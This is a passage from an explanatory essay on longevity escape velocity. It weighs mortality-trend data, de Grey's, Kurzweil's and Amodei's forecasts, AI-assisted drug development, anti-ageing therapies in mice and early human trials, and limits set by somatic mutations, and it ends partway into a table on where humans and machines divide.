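If r is smaller than b, the hazard still grows exponentially, but more slowly. At the threshold, where r equals b, it stays at h for ever, and if r is larger, it shrinks towards zero. A hazard that doubles every eight years has a b of just under 0.09, so it rises by about 9 per cent with each year of age. De Grey's 10 per cent is a round figure for this yearly increase.

The table applies this to a 60-year-old with a hazard of 1 per cent, taking b as 0.09.

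| Progress (r) | Hazard at 90 | Chance of reaching 90 | Chance of reaching 160 | Remaining life expectancy at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.9% | 21% | practically 0 | 21.5 years |
| 0.015 | 9.5% | 32% | practically 0 | 23.9 years |
| 0.03 | 6.0% | 43% | practically 0 | 27.1 years |
| 0.06 | 2.5% | 61% | 0.2% | 38.6 years |
| 0.09 | 1.0% | 74% | 37% | 100 years |
| 0.11 | 0.5% | 80% | 65% | infinite |

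An r of 0.015 is close to the recent pace among older Europeans and adds a little over two years to the life of a 60-year-old. Doubling it adds only about three more years. Most of the benefit comes near the threshold, so medicine could progress several times faster before anyone's life expectancy changed greatly.

In the last row the hazard halves every 35 years, so all future risks add up to a finite total of 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5. The chance of never dying of age-related causes is therefore e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. Remaining life expectancy is infinite because the average includes people who never die.

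Real people also die of causes that have little to do with age. *The Compensation Effect of Mortality* (Gavrilova and Gavrilov, 2025) uses the standard formula for this, in which the hazard at age x is A + R × e^(αx). R and α describe the part that rises with age (α is the b of this section), and A is a constant background risk. If A is one in 2,000 a year, nobody lives for ever, and the 60-year-old in the last row has about a 38 per cent chance of reaching 1,000.

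Reaching the threshold would require very large cuts in mortality. If r equalled b for the next fifty years, a 110-year-old in 2076 would be no more likely to die within a year than a 60-year-old is today. At present the risk at 110 is about fifty times as high. De Grey's first generation of therapies looks similarly ambitious. To give people the risk of death of someone 20 years younger, it would have to cut that risk to a sixth at every adult age, and the second generation would have to do the same again within 20 years.

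### The first 1,000-year-old

De Grey's most famous claim is that the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. This follows from his assumption that death rates fall by 10 per cent a year at all ages, indefinitely.

Suppose that b is still 0.09 and that there are a million people of every age when the fall begins. A 101-year-old then starts with a hazard of about 40 per cent and has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 150, so about one person of her age will do it. A 94-year-old, seven years younger, starts with a hazard of about 21 per cent and has the same chance of reaching 1,000.

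The age gap is so small because most of the danger comes early. The risk of death keeps falling, so the 101-year-old who reaches 150 has already been through more than half of the risk she will ever face. She differs from the 94-year-old in how frail each of them was at the start. De Grey expected that people who got the first therapies only just in time would outlive their parents by 20 or 30 years at most, because they would remain frail, while slightly younger people would never become so frail.

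However, the claim is sensitive to its assumptions. A yearly fall of 10 per cent is slightly faster than is needed to offset ageing when b is 0.09. If progress only matched ageing, each person's hazard would stay at its starting level, and the first 1,000-year-old would be about 32 years younger than the first 150-year-old. De Grey's version also requires treatments that work as well at 101 as at 50, and progress that continues for nine centuries. He presented the claim as a conditional, and in 2004 he thought effective rejuvenation therapies for people were at least 25 years away and possibly 100.

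### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil expects escape velocity much sooner. 24 Канал quotes him as saying that people already get back about four months of life for every year they live, and will get back a full year by 2029. His 2024 book puts escape velocity at 2030, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024). In October 2025 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that it would come by "roughly 2032", according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. In June 2026, Business Today (2026) still gave his date as 2032, and a blog post, *AI generates youth* (2026), gave his latest figure for the time regained as five months a year.

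By Kurzweil's forecasts, longevity escape velocity was about six years away in the summer of 2024 and still about six years away in the summer of 2026. Two years is too short a record to discredit him. But according to Ynetnews, many experts consider his predictions in biology and medicine more optimistic than those about computing, and sometimes too early.

The figure of four or five months means little without an age. A man of 60 loses about nine months of remaining life expectancy in a year without medical progress, so he needs nine months back to stay level. In the example above, progress at 1.5 per cent a year gives him back about seven weeks. A 90-year-old in the same example loses less than four months a year, because the risk of dying is higher at that age and surviving a year therefore adds more to the age he can expect to reach. If medicine gave 90-year-olds back five months a year,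 they would already have reached escape velocity. Kurzweil's number makes more sense as a gain in life expectancy at birth, but such gains come partly from fewer children dying, which does not extend an adult's remaining years.

The forecast for 2032 can at least be tested. If Kurzweil is right, death rates at adult ages should by then be falling by about 9 per cent a year, and should keep falling at that rate. One year's drop would not be enough to confirm the forecast, since death rates also fall when an epidemic ends. Kurzweil adds that the people most diligent about their health will benefit first. This makes the forecast harder to check, because national statistics do not count such people separately.

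S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago and the best-known critic of radical life extension, has dismissed escape velocity as a kind of voodoo demography. One of his objections is that researchers would have to show that a treatment lowers deaths from all causes, since a person saved from one disease may soon die of another. Trials of treatments against ageing are slow, so it might take decades to prove that even a successful therapy introduced by 2029 works.

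### How fast death rates are falling

Olshansky's other objection comes from the data. In 2024 he and his colleagues published a study of death rates between 1990 and 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight longest-lived countries. They defined "radical life extension" as a continuation of the twentieth-century trend, in which life expectancy at birth rose by about 0.3 years each year, a much weaker claim than Kurzweil's. As Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* explained, they found that gains had slowed in all of these places except South Korea and Hong Kong. Outside the United States, life expectancy rose by an average of 6.5 years over the period, or about 0.22 years each year.

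At current death rates, few people born in these places will reach 100. The share is highest in Hong Kong, at 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys. Olshansky predicted in 1990 that average life expectancy was highly unlikely to exceed 85, and he regards the new results as confirmation.

The study also estimated how far death rates would have to fall to add each further year of life expectancy. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on a website that campaigns for longer lives, raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require death rates 9.5 per cent lower. That is close to de Grey's threshold, so for men his definition requires almost the same rate of progress as the popular one that Steele uses, in which life expectancy rises by more than a year every year. For women, going from 88 to 89 would require a cut of 20.3 per cent, so the popular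 definition is harder to satisfy than de Grey's.

All of this relies on period figures, which a bad decade can distort. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) avoids this problem by forecasting the rest of the lives of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Among people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. All six forecasting methods instead gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years, a slowdown of 37 to 52 per cent, and none predicted that any group would reach an average of 100.

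Some of these methods have been too pessimistic before. When the researchers used them to forecast how long people born between 1919 and 1938 would live, a group whose deaths are mostly on record, the errors were 13 to 79 per cent as large as the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend. The slowdown is still probably real, because most of it has already happened. In Switzerland, which the researchers examined in detail, more than half of it comes from death rates among children under five, which had fallen so far by the middle of the century that they could fall little further.

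The slowdown in life expectancy gains matters less for escape velocity than the headlines suggest, because further falls in infant mortality would not extend old age. In the Swiss figures, the contribution from people over 60 barely changed, from 0.11 years per cohort to a forecast 0.09. The stronger evidence against an early escape velocity is that progress among the old was slow even in the decades when life expectancy rose quickly. When Andrade and colleagues doubled all future improvements in death rates, the total Swiss gain rose only from 0.20 to 0.32 years per cohort.

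The trend in some regions of Europe is more hopeful. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) followed life expectancy in 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Average gains fell by about half, to 55 days a year for men and 35 for women. But in the tenth of regions with the longest lives, gains remained at around two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. The regions that led in the 1990s later slowed, and others overtook them; the western part of inner London rose from 132nd place for men in 2005 to first in 2019. Whichever regions lead at a given time are the right ones to watch for signs that human life is near a limit, and life expectancy in the leading regions was still rising at the end of the study.

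Mortality is falling far too slowly for escape velocity, though. In the 2010s the risk of dying between 75 and 84 fell by 1.4 per cent a year for both sexes. Between 55 and 74 it fell by 1.2 per cent a year for men and only 0.7 per cent for women, and in parts of Germany it was rising by the end of the decade. To reach the threshold, progress would have to be about six times as fast at ages 75 to 84, and about twelve times as fast for women aged 55 to 74.

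The simple model also assumes that medicine lowers the hazard by the same proportion at every age, which historically it has not. Gavrilova and Gavrilov compared death rates across the world and found that populations with a low hazard in early adulthood tend to have one that rises more steeply with age. In industrialised countries, the mortality curves meet between ages 95 and 100, about where they met more than thirty years ago. This convergence is visible in the raw death rates without any curve-fitting, which counts against some researchers' suspicion that it is a statistical artefact. Japanese women are a partial exception, with unusually low mortality at advanced ages.

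If a treatment halved the hazard at 60 but left the hazard at 96 unchanged, the 60-year-old woman in the table would gain about three years. If it halved the hazard at every age, she would gain more than six. In the first case b would also rise from 0.09 to about 0.11, so the threshold for escape velocity would be harder to reach. Gavrilova and Gavrilov therefore regard the effect as a major obstacle to radical life extension. They add that substantial extensions of life in animals have come mostly from making the curve less steep, whereas in people it has become steeper.

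### What past trends cannot rule out

Supporters of life extension accept most of these numbers but deny that they settle the question. William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing at Harvard, argued in *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024) that nobody had implemented a strategy to slow ageing between 1990 and 2019. Public health efforts had aimed to prevent early deaths, and had succeeded. Past data can show the limit of that approach, but not whether treating ageing itself would overcome it.

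This is a good reply, because forecasters have been wrong in this way before. In the 1960s, as Bonnet and colleagues recall, many believed that death rates had little further to fall once infectious diseases were under control, but better prevention and treatment of heart disease then brought them down again. Olshansky's paper also allows for further progress. It describes the limits as "not brick walls" and calls radical life extension implausible only if biological ageing cannot be slowed. De Grey complained that the paper does not support its title, which calls radical life extension implausible in this century without stating that condition.

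But de Grey himself said the evidence is solid that longevity will rise by more than another decade only with fundamental breakthroughs against ageing. The biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already born would live to 150. Austad says they agreed from the start that this would take a breakthrough in the biology of ageing, probably by mid-century, and that the new study doesn't change the bet. The two men disagree only about how likely the breakthrough is.

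If that is right, the trend in life expectancy will not reach escape velocity by continuing. This is compatible with de Grey's argument, which always relied on therapies that did not yet exist. It is a bigger problem for Kurzweil, who claims that people already regain some months of life expectancy each year and that the gain will rise to twelve. Past gains came mainly from treating diseases and preventing early deaths, so they are not evidence that medicine is close to repairing ageing. For Kurzweil's date to be right, death rates among the old would have to start falling about six times as fast within six years, because of treatments that did not contribute to any trend demographers have measured.

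## Can AI deliver treatments for ageing?

Past medical progress has been far too slow to reach escape velocity, so the case for postponing death depends on treatments nobody has yet invented. Many advocates expect AI to invent them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who formerly worked in biology and neuroscience, argues this in detail in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century", and that people might then live to about 150.

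### The compressed century

The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei defines this as a system that is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for weeks, and can direct laboratory robots and human technicians. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought such a system could exist as early as 2026. But the leading models still do not meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees, so the 5 to 10 years have probably not begun.

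Such a system would do the whole job of a research biologist, from choosing experiments to inventing instruments. Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as cheap genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks a shortage of talent limits how often they are made. His evidence is that the same few researchers make many of them, often with little money, and that many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. If talent is the limit, millions of talented machines might find such tools ten times as fast.

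The examples are weaker evidence than they seem. CRISPR looks overdue because people now know that it worked, but in 1990 it was one of thousands of bacterial curiosities, most of which have led to nothing useful. Researchers who make one great discovery also attract the money and colleagues that help them make the next, so repeated success is not purely a sign of talent.

Amodei does not expect a hundredfold acceleration, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. A thousand years of progress in ten is the same average rate as 100 years in one, but only the longer period leaves time for several successive rounds of experiments.

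### From 75 to 150

Amodei gets the figure of 150 by extending a trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so he considers another doubling "on trend". He acknowledges that these gains came mostly from preventing childhood deaths, but this is a bigger problem for the extrapolation than he allows.

In a population where 40 per cent of people die in early childhood, at an average age of 2, and the rest die at an average age of 65, life expectancy at birth is about 40 years (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 65). If doctors prevent all the childhood deaths, and the children they save live as long as everyone else, life expectancy rises to 65 even though adults live no longer than before. A country can make that gain only once. In the United States, life expectancy at birth rose by about 30 years during the twentieth century, but a 65-year-old's remaining life expectancy rose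 only from about 12 years to about 18.

Another doubling of life expectancy would have to come almost entirely from lower mortality among adults. Since an adult's risk of dying doubles every eight years, a treatment that lowered it by the same proportion at every age would have to halve it more than nine times, to about 1/660 of its present level, to postpone death by 75 years.

Amodei replies that smooth trends in complex things always come from adding up very different components, so science would probably find a way to continue this one. Kurzweil makes the same argument about successive S-curves in computing. But the rise in life expectancy has already slowed, as the forecasts for rich countries show. Amodei's biological evidence is better. He writes that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent and that some turtles live for 200 years. These cases suggest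 that no general law of biology rules out a lifespan of 150 years, though they don't show how humans could live that long.

### Faster discovery, slow trials

A drug can take as long as 15 years to reach patients, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Suppose one takes 12 years, with 4 for discovery and 8 for trials and approval. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the 4 years become 0.4, and the drug still takes 8.4 years. Making discovery instantaneous would save only another five months.

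AI could also allow researchers to run many more projects at once. A hundred projects in parallel would produce far more drugs than one, but the first drug would still take 8.4 years. Most of medicine would benefit greatly, because a hundred new drugs could help patients with a hundred different diseases, and none of the drugs would have to build on another. Amodei's compressed century is most plausible as a forecast about many separate diseases.

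Escape velocity also requires successive generations of therapy, each dealing with the problems the last one left. Researchers cannot study what goes wrong in a treated 130-year-old until someone has reached that age. Even before then, they must wait to see how the first treatments work in patients. A century has room for eight successive generations of drugs that take 12 years each, but ten years has room for only one, even if each generation takes 8.4 years.

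The longer the time between generations of treatments, the more effective each one must also be. A person's risk of dying rises by about 9 per cent a year, and each new generation must cancel the rise since the previous one.

| Time between generations | Cut in the risk of death needed each time |
|---|---|
| 20 years (de Grey's scenario) | 83% |
| 12 years (no help from AI) | 66% |
| 8.4 years (discovery ten times faster) | 53% |
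| 1.4 years (trials shortened to one year as well) | 12% |

Developing several treatments at once can produce the larger cuts in risk if the treatments work independently. Seven drugs that each removed 10 per cent of the risk would together remove 52 per cent, almost enough for a cycle of 8.4 years. But researchers would then need another seven equally good drugs for the next cycle, aimed at whatever was still killing people. If trials were shorter, each cycle would need only a modest improvement.

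Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so better drugs could make them much shorter. The statistics support him. A standard trial needs to record about 88 deaths to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a treatment that halves the risk of death, and about 3,800 to detect one that cuts the risk by a tenth. Among 60-year-olds with a 1 per cent annual risk of death, the first trial would need to follow about 12,000 people for a year and the second about 400,000. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei says two months should have been enough.

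Vaccine trials gave quick answers partly because so many people were catching the virus. The benefit of slowing ageing would appear more gradually. A drug that halved the speed of ageing would be among the greatest advances in medicine, but after a year the risk of death would be only about 4 per cent lower than without the drug, because it would have risen by 4.5 per cent instead of 9. Halving the risk would take 15 years. A therapy that removed existing damage could have a measurable effect much sooner, which gives researchers a practical reason to prefer rejuvenation to slowing ageing. Amodei accepts that drugs against ageing need a faster way of testing. In a footnote, he adds that people might double the human lifespan within his timeframe of 5 to 10 years without yet knowing they had done so.

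### Biomarkers and simulated trials

He guesses that the most important missing piece is a reliable biomarker of ageing, which researchers could measure instead of waiting for people to die. The best-known candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical tags on DNA. Steve Horvath's 2013 clock uses the tags at 353 sites and typically estimates a person's age to within four years. If a treatment made a 60-year-old's cells resemble a 50-year-old's within six months, a trial might take only that long.

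However, something can predict age without causing death. Grey hair, for example, predicts age, but dyeing it does not protect the heart. Amodei therefore wants a biomarker that is not subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people try to improve it. Medicine has been misled by a biomarker before. The drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by about 70 per cent, but Pfizer abandoned it in 2006 because more patients were dying on the drug than without it.

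To validate a biomarker of ageing, researchers would need at least one long trial showing that treatments which improve it also make people live longer. They could then test later treatments that work the same way faster. A treatment that works by a different mechanism would need its own long trial, because it might improve the biomarker without improving survival. A good biomarker could eventually save decades, but validating it could take too long for it to help in the first decade.

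Amodei also hopes that better laboratory models or computer simulations will predict how people respond to a drug. A simulation accurate enough to replace a trial of an ageing treatment would need data on how treated people age, and nobody has such data yet. Simulations could be useful sooner for rejecting bad drugs. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* cites US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures showing that about 70 per cent of drugs pass phase 1, which tests safety. About 33 per cent of those pass phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 25 to 30 per cent of those pass phase 3, the large final test. About 6 per cent of drugs pass all three. If simulations screened out half of the drugs that would fail before their trials began, about 11 per cent of the drugs entering trials would succeed. Companies would waste much less money, but each successful drug would still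 spend as long in trials.

### How AI-designed drugs have fared

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Few such drugs have reached human trials. Those that have tend to do better than other drugs in phase 1, but Bilodeau reports that the advantage may not last into later phases. A possible explanation is that AI is better at designing safe, predictable molecules than at identifying what causes a disease. Some of the drugs have failed, including Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, which did not get beyond an early trial.

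The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The FDA should decide on it in early 2027. AJMC (2026) reported that in phase 3 trials, 52 to 61 per cent of patients improved by at least 90 per cent on their symptom score, and about 25 to 33 per cent had completely clear skin. The pill also outperformed a rival, Sotyktu, in a direct comparison, according to BioSpace. But how much credit AI deserves is debatable, because Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with conventional physics simulations.

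Rentosertib is a purer case because AI both identified its target, an enzyme called TNIK, and helped to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that mainly affects older people. In a trial of 71 patients in China, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But if the two groups are treated as independent, the margins of error that AJMC gives imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −11 to 248 millilitres for the difference, so it could be due to chance. Some patients also stopped treatment because of liver damage or diarrhoea.

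The drug's history shows why clinical testing is slow. Patients took it for only 12 weeks, but the trial ran from April 2023 to August 2024, according to Springer Nature Communities, because the researchers had to find suitable patients at 21 hospitals and clinics. Almost two more years passed before Insilico announced the start of phase 3 in July 2026. That trial will give 320 patients the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*. Enrolling them at the earlier trial's rate would take nearly five years, though a larger trial can use more hospitals.

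Neither drug treats ageing itself. Both show that AI can contribute to useful medicines, but so far there is no sign of trials becoming ten times faster.

### Repairing seven kinds of damage

De Grey's programme is the most systematic plan for treating ageing directly. He argues that doctors only need to repair the damage to the body before it becomes dangerous. They don't need to understand everything that causes it, just as a mechanic can keep a vintage car running without a complete theory of rust. He sorts the damage into seven kinds and proposes a repair for each.

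| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Lost cells that the body does not replace | Stem cells or transplanted tissue |
| Cancerous cells | Deleting the genes that let cells divide without limit, and topping up stem cells regularly |
| Senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but do not die | Drugs or immune treatments that kill them |
| Mutations in mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy | Backup copies of mitochondrial genes in the cell nucleus |
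| Waste inside cells | Enzymes, for example from microbes, that digest it |
| Waste between cells, such as amyloid plaques in the brain | Antibodies that clear it |
| Stiffening of the material between cells | Drugs that break the chemical cross-links |

The programme suits AI fairly well because researchers can work on all seven repairs at once. But nobody knows whether the list is complete, or how much each repair would help. Twenty-eight researchers objected in *EMBO Reports* in 2005 that none of de Grey's proposals had ever lengthened the life of any organism. They included Steven Austad, even though he had bet that someone would live to 150.

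The evidence has improved since then. In 2016 Darren Baker and colleagues reported that removing senescent cells from genetically modified mice lengthened their median lifespan by about 25 per cent. Results in humans are less encouraging. The antibody lecanemab clears much of the amyloid from the brains of people with early Alzheimer's disease, but over 18 months it slowed their decline by only 27 per cent. Removing one kind of damage may come too late if it has already caused others. De Grey would say this is why the repairs must be combined.

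### Drug combinations in mice

Drug combinations have produced some of the best results in mice. In 2025 Lisonia Gkioni, Linda Partridge and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported giving mice rapamycin, which suppresses the immune system, together with trametinib, a cancer drug. The two act on different parts of the network that cells use to sense nutrients and control growth. Together they lengthened median lifespan by 35 per cent in females and 27 per cent in males. Rapamycin alone added about 17 per cent and trametinib 7 to 10 per cent, so the combined effect was at least as large as the sum of the separate effects.

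These mice began treatment as young adults, whereas most people would want to start much later. Anissa Widjaja and colleagues showed in 2024 that a late start can also work. They began giving mice an antibody against interleukin-11, a protein that promotes inflammation, at 75 weeks old, which roughly corresponds to a person's fifties. Median lifespan rose by 22.5 per cent in males and 25 per cent in females.

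Applying these percentages to people would be a mistake. Most laboratory mice die of cancer, so a drug that delays tumours can lengthen their lives considerably without slowing the rest of ageing. Long-lived animals may also have less to gain. Eating much less can lengthen a mouse's life by a third or more, but only one of the two long studies in rhesus monkeys found a clear survival benefit. De Grey has proposed a stricter test for mice, in which researchers start treatment at 18 months or later and add at least a year to both the average and the maximum lifespan, in a strain that normally lives for 30 months. A treatment that passed would double the time the animals had left. Neither that nor a 35 per cent improvement would amount to escape velocity, which requires better treatments to keep arriving.

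### Making old cells young

Partial reprogramming is an attempt to reverse several signs of ageing at once. Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012 for work showing that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell, which can become any type of cell. Heart cells that became stem cells would no longer work as heart cells, so researchers turn on some of the genes for a limited time, hoping to make a cell younger without changing its type. In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard and its collaborators used three of the genes, OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4, to regrow damaged optic nerves in mice and restore some lost vision.

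Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, is running the first human trial of this approach. Its treatment, ER-100, is for glaucoma, in which the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain gradually die. Doctors inject one eye with a harmless virus that carries the three genes into these cells. Participants take the antibiotic doxycycline daily for eight weeks, and the genes are active only while they take it. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reports that the company announced its first patient on 9 June 2026.

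The trial will enrol up to 18 people aged 40 to 85, twelve with glaucoma and six with NAION, a condition in which poor blood supply suddenly damages the optic nerve. The trial's main purpose is to test safety. The registration, as listed by Tundra Space, allows up to five years of follow-up and gives a completion date of March 2032.

Park's *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (2026) reports the first results, which researchers presented at an ophthalmology meeting in October. The results cover three glaucoma patients who received the lowest dose, about 200 billion virus particles. By day 56 none had suffered a serious adverse event, and the trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose for the next patients. Two of the three also saw better. Life Biosciences' *Pipeline* reports that at least 28 per cent of the points in each of these two patients' visual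 fields improved by more than 4 decibels. A 4-decibel gain means a patient can detect a light about 2.5 times dimmer than before.

This is encouraging but very weak evidence that the treatment works. The trial has no control group, and both the patients and their doctors know who is receiving the treatment. Readings from damaged parts of the eye vary a lot from one test to the next, and people often improve with practice. Day 56 was also the last day of doxycycline, so the results do not show whether the gains persist after the genes switch off. DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, adds that it is not yet known whether the patients' overall visual fields and eye-chart results will also improve.

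Even a complete success would be a long way from treating ageing. The injection reaches only one eye and can help only nerve cells that are still alive. Treating a whole body would require a vastly larger dose, and high doses of similar viruses have killed patients in other gene therapy trials. Reprogramming could also push some cells towards cancer. Matt Kaeberlein, a longevity researcher quoted by Ledford, considers the potential for catastrophic side effects high. He thinks the eye is a sensible place to start because side effects there are less likely to be fatal. The company's chief scientist says it is not currently attempting whole-body rejuvenation.

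Reprogramming also makes it harder to trust the biomarkers that are supposed to speed up trials. Life Biosciences reports that ER-100 restores a more youthful pattern of chemical tags on DNA in animals. Epigenetic clocks estimate age from these tags, so a treatment could lower the estimate directly while leaving other damage in place.

Survival is a better test. In 2024 Carolina Cano Macip and colleagues gave the same three genes to 124-week-old mice and reported that the treatment raised median remaining lifespan by 109 per cent, from about 9 weeks to about 18.5. Measured from birth, however, the treated mice lived only about 7 per cent longer than the untreated ones.

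### Kurzweil's nanorobots

Kurzweil expects drugs and gene therapies to be a temporary measure. He predicts that in the 2030s people will have microscopic robots in their blood that destroy germs and tumours, clear away waste and repair cells one at a time. Patients would then not need a separate drug for each type of damage. In principle, engineers could update the robots' software without replacing them, which would shorten the time between generations of therapy.

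The most detailed designs come from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. In 1998 he described the respirocyte, an artificial red blood cell a thousandth of a millimetre across. It would be a diamond-like sphere that stored oxygen at up to 1,000 times atmospheric pressure and could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. Freitas's calculations suggest that such a device is physically possible, but they don't show how to build one atom by atom, let alone trillions.

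Researchers have built much simpler devices. In 2018 Suping Li and colleagues folded DNA into tiny tubes that opened when they met a protein found in the blood vessels of tumours. In mice, the tubes released a clotting enzyme that cut off the blood supply to tumours and shrank them. The tubes act as a targeted drug and cannot diagnose and repair a cell. AI might help design better devices, but a nanorobot would still have to pass trials, and regulators would probably want a new trial after any software update that changed what it did inside the body.

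### The limit set by mutations

Somatic mutations are a form of damage that is especially difficult for all of these approaches to reverse. They are changes in DNA that the body's cells accumulate throughout life and that children do not inherit. The mutations differ from cell to cell, so no single drug or gene therapy can correct them all. Reprogramming changes which genes are active but not their DNA sequence.

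Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues estimated in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (June 2026) how long people would live if medicine cured every aspect of ageing except somatic mutations. They started with a population whose risk of death always stays at that of a 30-year-old in Switzerland, about one in 2,500 a year. Half of these people would still be alive after 1,759 years. The model then adds deaths from mutations.

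Brain neurons gain about 24 mutations a year, and the researchers estimate that roughly one mutation in 10,000 is lethal to the cell. Such mutations therefore kill about 0.24 per cent of the remaining neurons each year. If a brain starts with K cells and loses them at a rate μ, it has K × e^(−μt) left after t years, and the person dies when this number falls below a threshold. In the model, half of all brains have failed by 198 years, when a typical one has lost about 38 per cent of its neurons. Heart muscle cells die slightly faster, but the heart can tolerate a greater loss, so half of all hearts last at least 212 years.

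In the simulations, organs that can replace their cells last far longer. The liver typically lasts more than 37,000 years without help from stem cells, and no liver failed within 100,000 years with it. The cells that renew the airway lining do run out of divisions, but only after more than 4,000 years.

A person needs all these organs at once. When Efimov and colleagues included all of them along with the background risk of death, the median lifespan fell from 1,759 years to 156. This assumes that organs fail independently. The median could be as high as 194 years if organs tended to fail together, or as low as 146 if one organ's failure made another's less likely.

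The range from 146 to 194 years reflects only uncertainty about the relationship between the organs. Varying just the death rate of neurons within its 95 per cent confidence interval gives a median brain lifetime of about 122 to 316 years. The probability that a mutation is lethal is even harder to measure, and the researchers found that plausible values for it could change the results by a factor of ten or more. They chose values near the pessimistic end, so the real limit could be considerably higher.

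Other simplifications make the estimate too optimistic. The model leaves out mutations that damage a cell without killing it, and assumes that the immune system continues to destroy cancers as well as it does in a young adult. It also covers only four cell types. The paper calls its result an upper bound because adding these factors would lower it, but the result is an upper bound only if the paper has not overestimated the rate of lethal mutations.

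In the model, a lifespan of 150 years, Amodei's figure, is within reach even without any means of preventing or repairing mutations, but de Grey's 1,000 years is not. De Grey has argued that mutations in the cell nucleus matter within a normal lifespan only because they cause cancer. The model is roughly compatible with this, since an 80-year-old would have lost less than a fifth of their neurons to mutations. The losses become fatal only after other treatments have kept the person alive for another century, so a later generation of therapies would have to address them.

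One way AI might deliver treatments for ageing is by slowing the mutations that kill neurons. Halving the rate at which they do so would double the time before the brain failed. Bowhead whales have already evolved to accumulate mutations much more slowly than other mammals.

The other approach is to replace the cells or the whole organ. The model's limit assumes no transplants, and its results for the liver show how effective replacement can be. Surgeons already transplant hearts, but even if a supply of new hearts prevented every death from a failing heart, the median lifespan would rise only to about 194 years, because the brain would still fail. Efimov and colleagues suggest that replacing neurons may be the only viable way past 150.

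Researchers have made some progress in replacing neurons in animals. In 2016 Susanne Falkner and colleagues transplanted embryonic neurons into the visual cortex of adult mice, where the neurons formed appropriate connections and responded to what the mice saw. A human brain would be far harder to renew, because much of what a person remembers depends on how the old neurons are connected. Surgeons would have to replace these neurons slowly enough for the new cells to take over their connections, or the patient would lose memories.

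## Where does the human end and the machine begin?

Someone who reached 150 with transplanted organs and new neurons would still consist of human tissue. Kurzweil expects people to add electronic parts to their bodies as well, until nothing separates them from their machines. Whether that is possible, or has partly happened already, depends on what the boundary between human and machine is.

The line between human and machine could separate living tissue from manufactured parts. It could instead depend on location, so that anything inside the body counts as part of the person. It could also depend on control, so that a device is part of a person if she directs what it does. Or it could separate the thinking she does herself from the thinking a machine does for her.

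The table applies these criteria to five cases. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses for the nerve that runs from the ear to the brain. The speech implant is a brain-computer interface, a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it.

| | Material | Location | Control | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | Manufactured | Inside | A program that a doctor sets | It does none |
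| Cochlear implant | Manufactured | Partly inside | The wearer turns it on and off, but its processor filters the sound | The person's |
| Speech implant that predicts words | Manufactured | Electrodes inside, computers outside | The person, who can correct it | The person chooses the message, and software helps to choose the words |
| Phone | Manufactured | Outside | Mostly the person | Depends on the use |
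| AI assistant that drafts a person's decisions | Manufactured | Outside | The person, who can reject a draft | Mostly the machine's |

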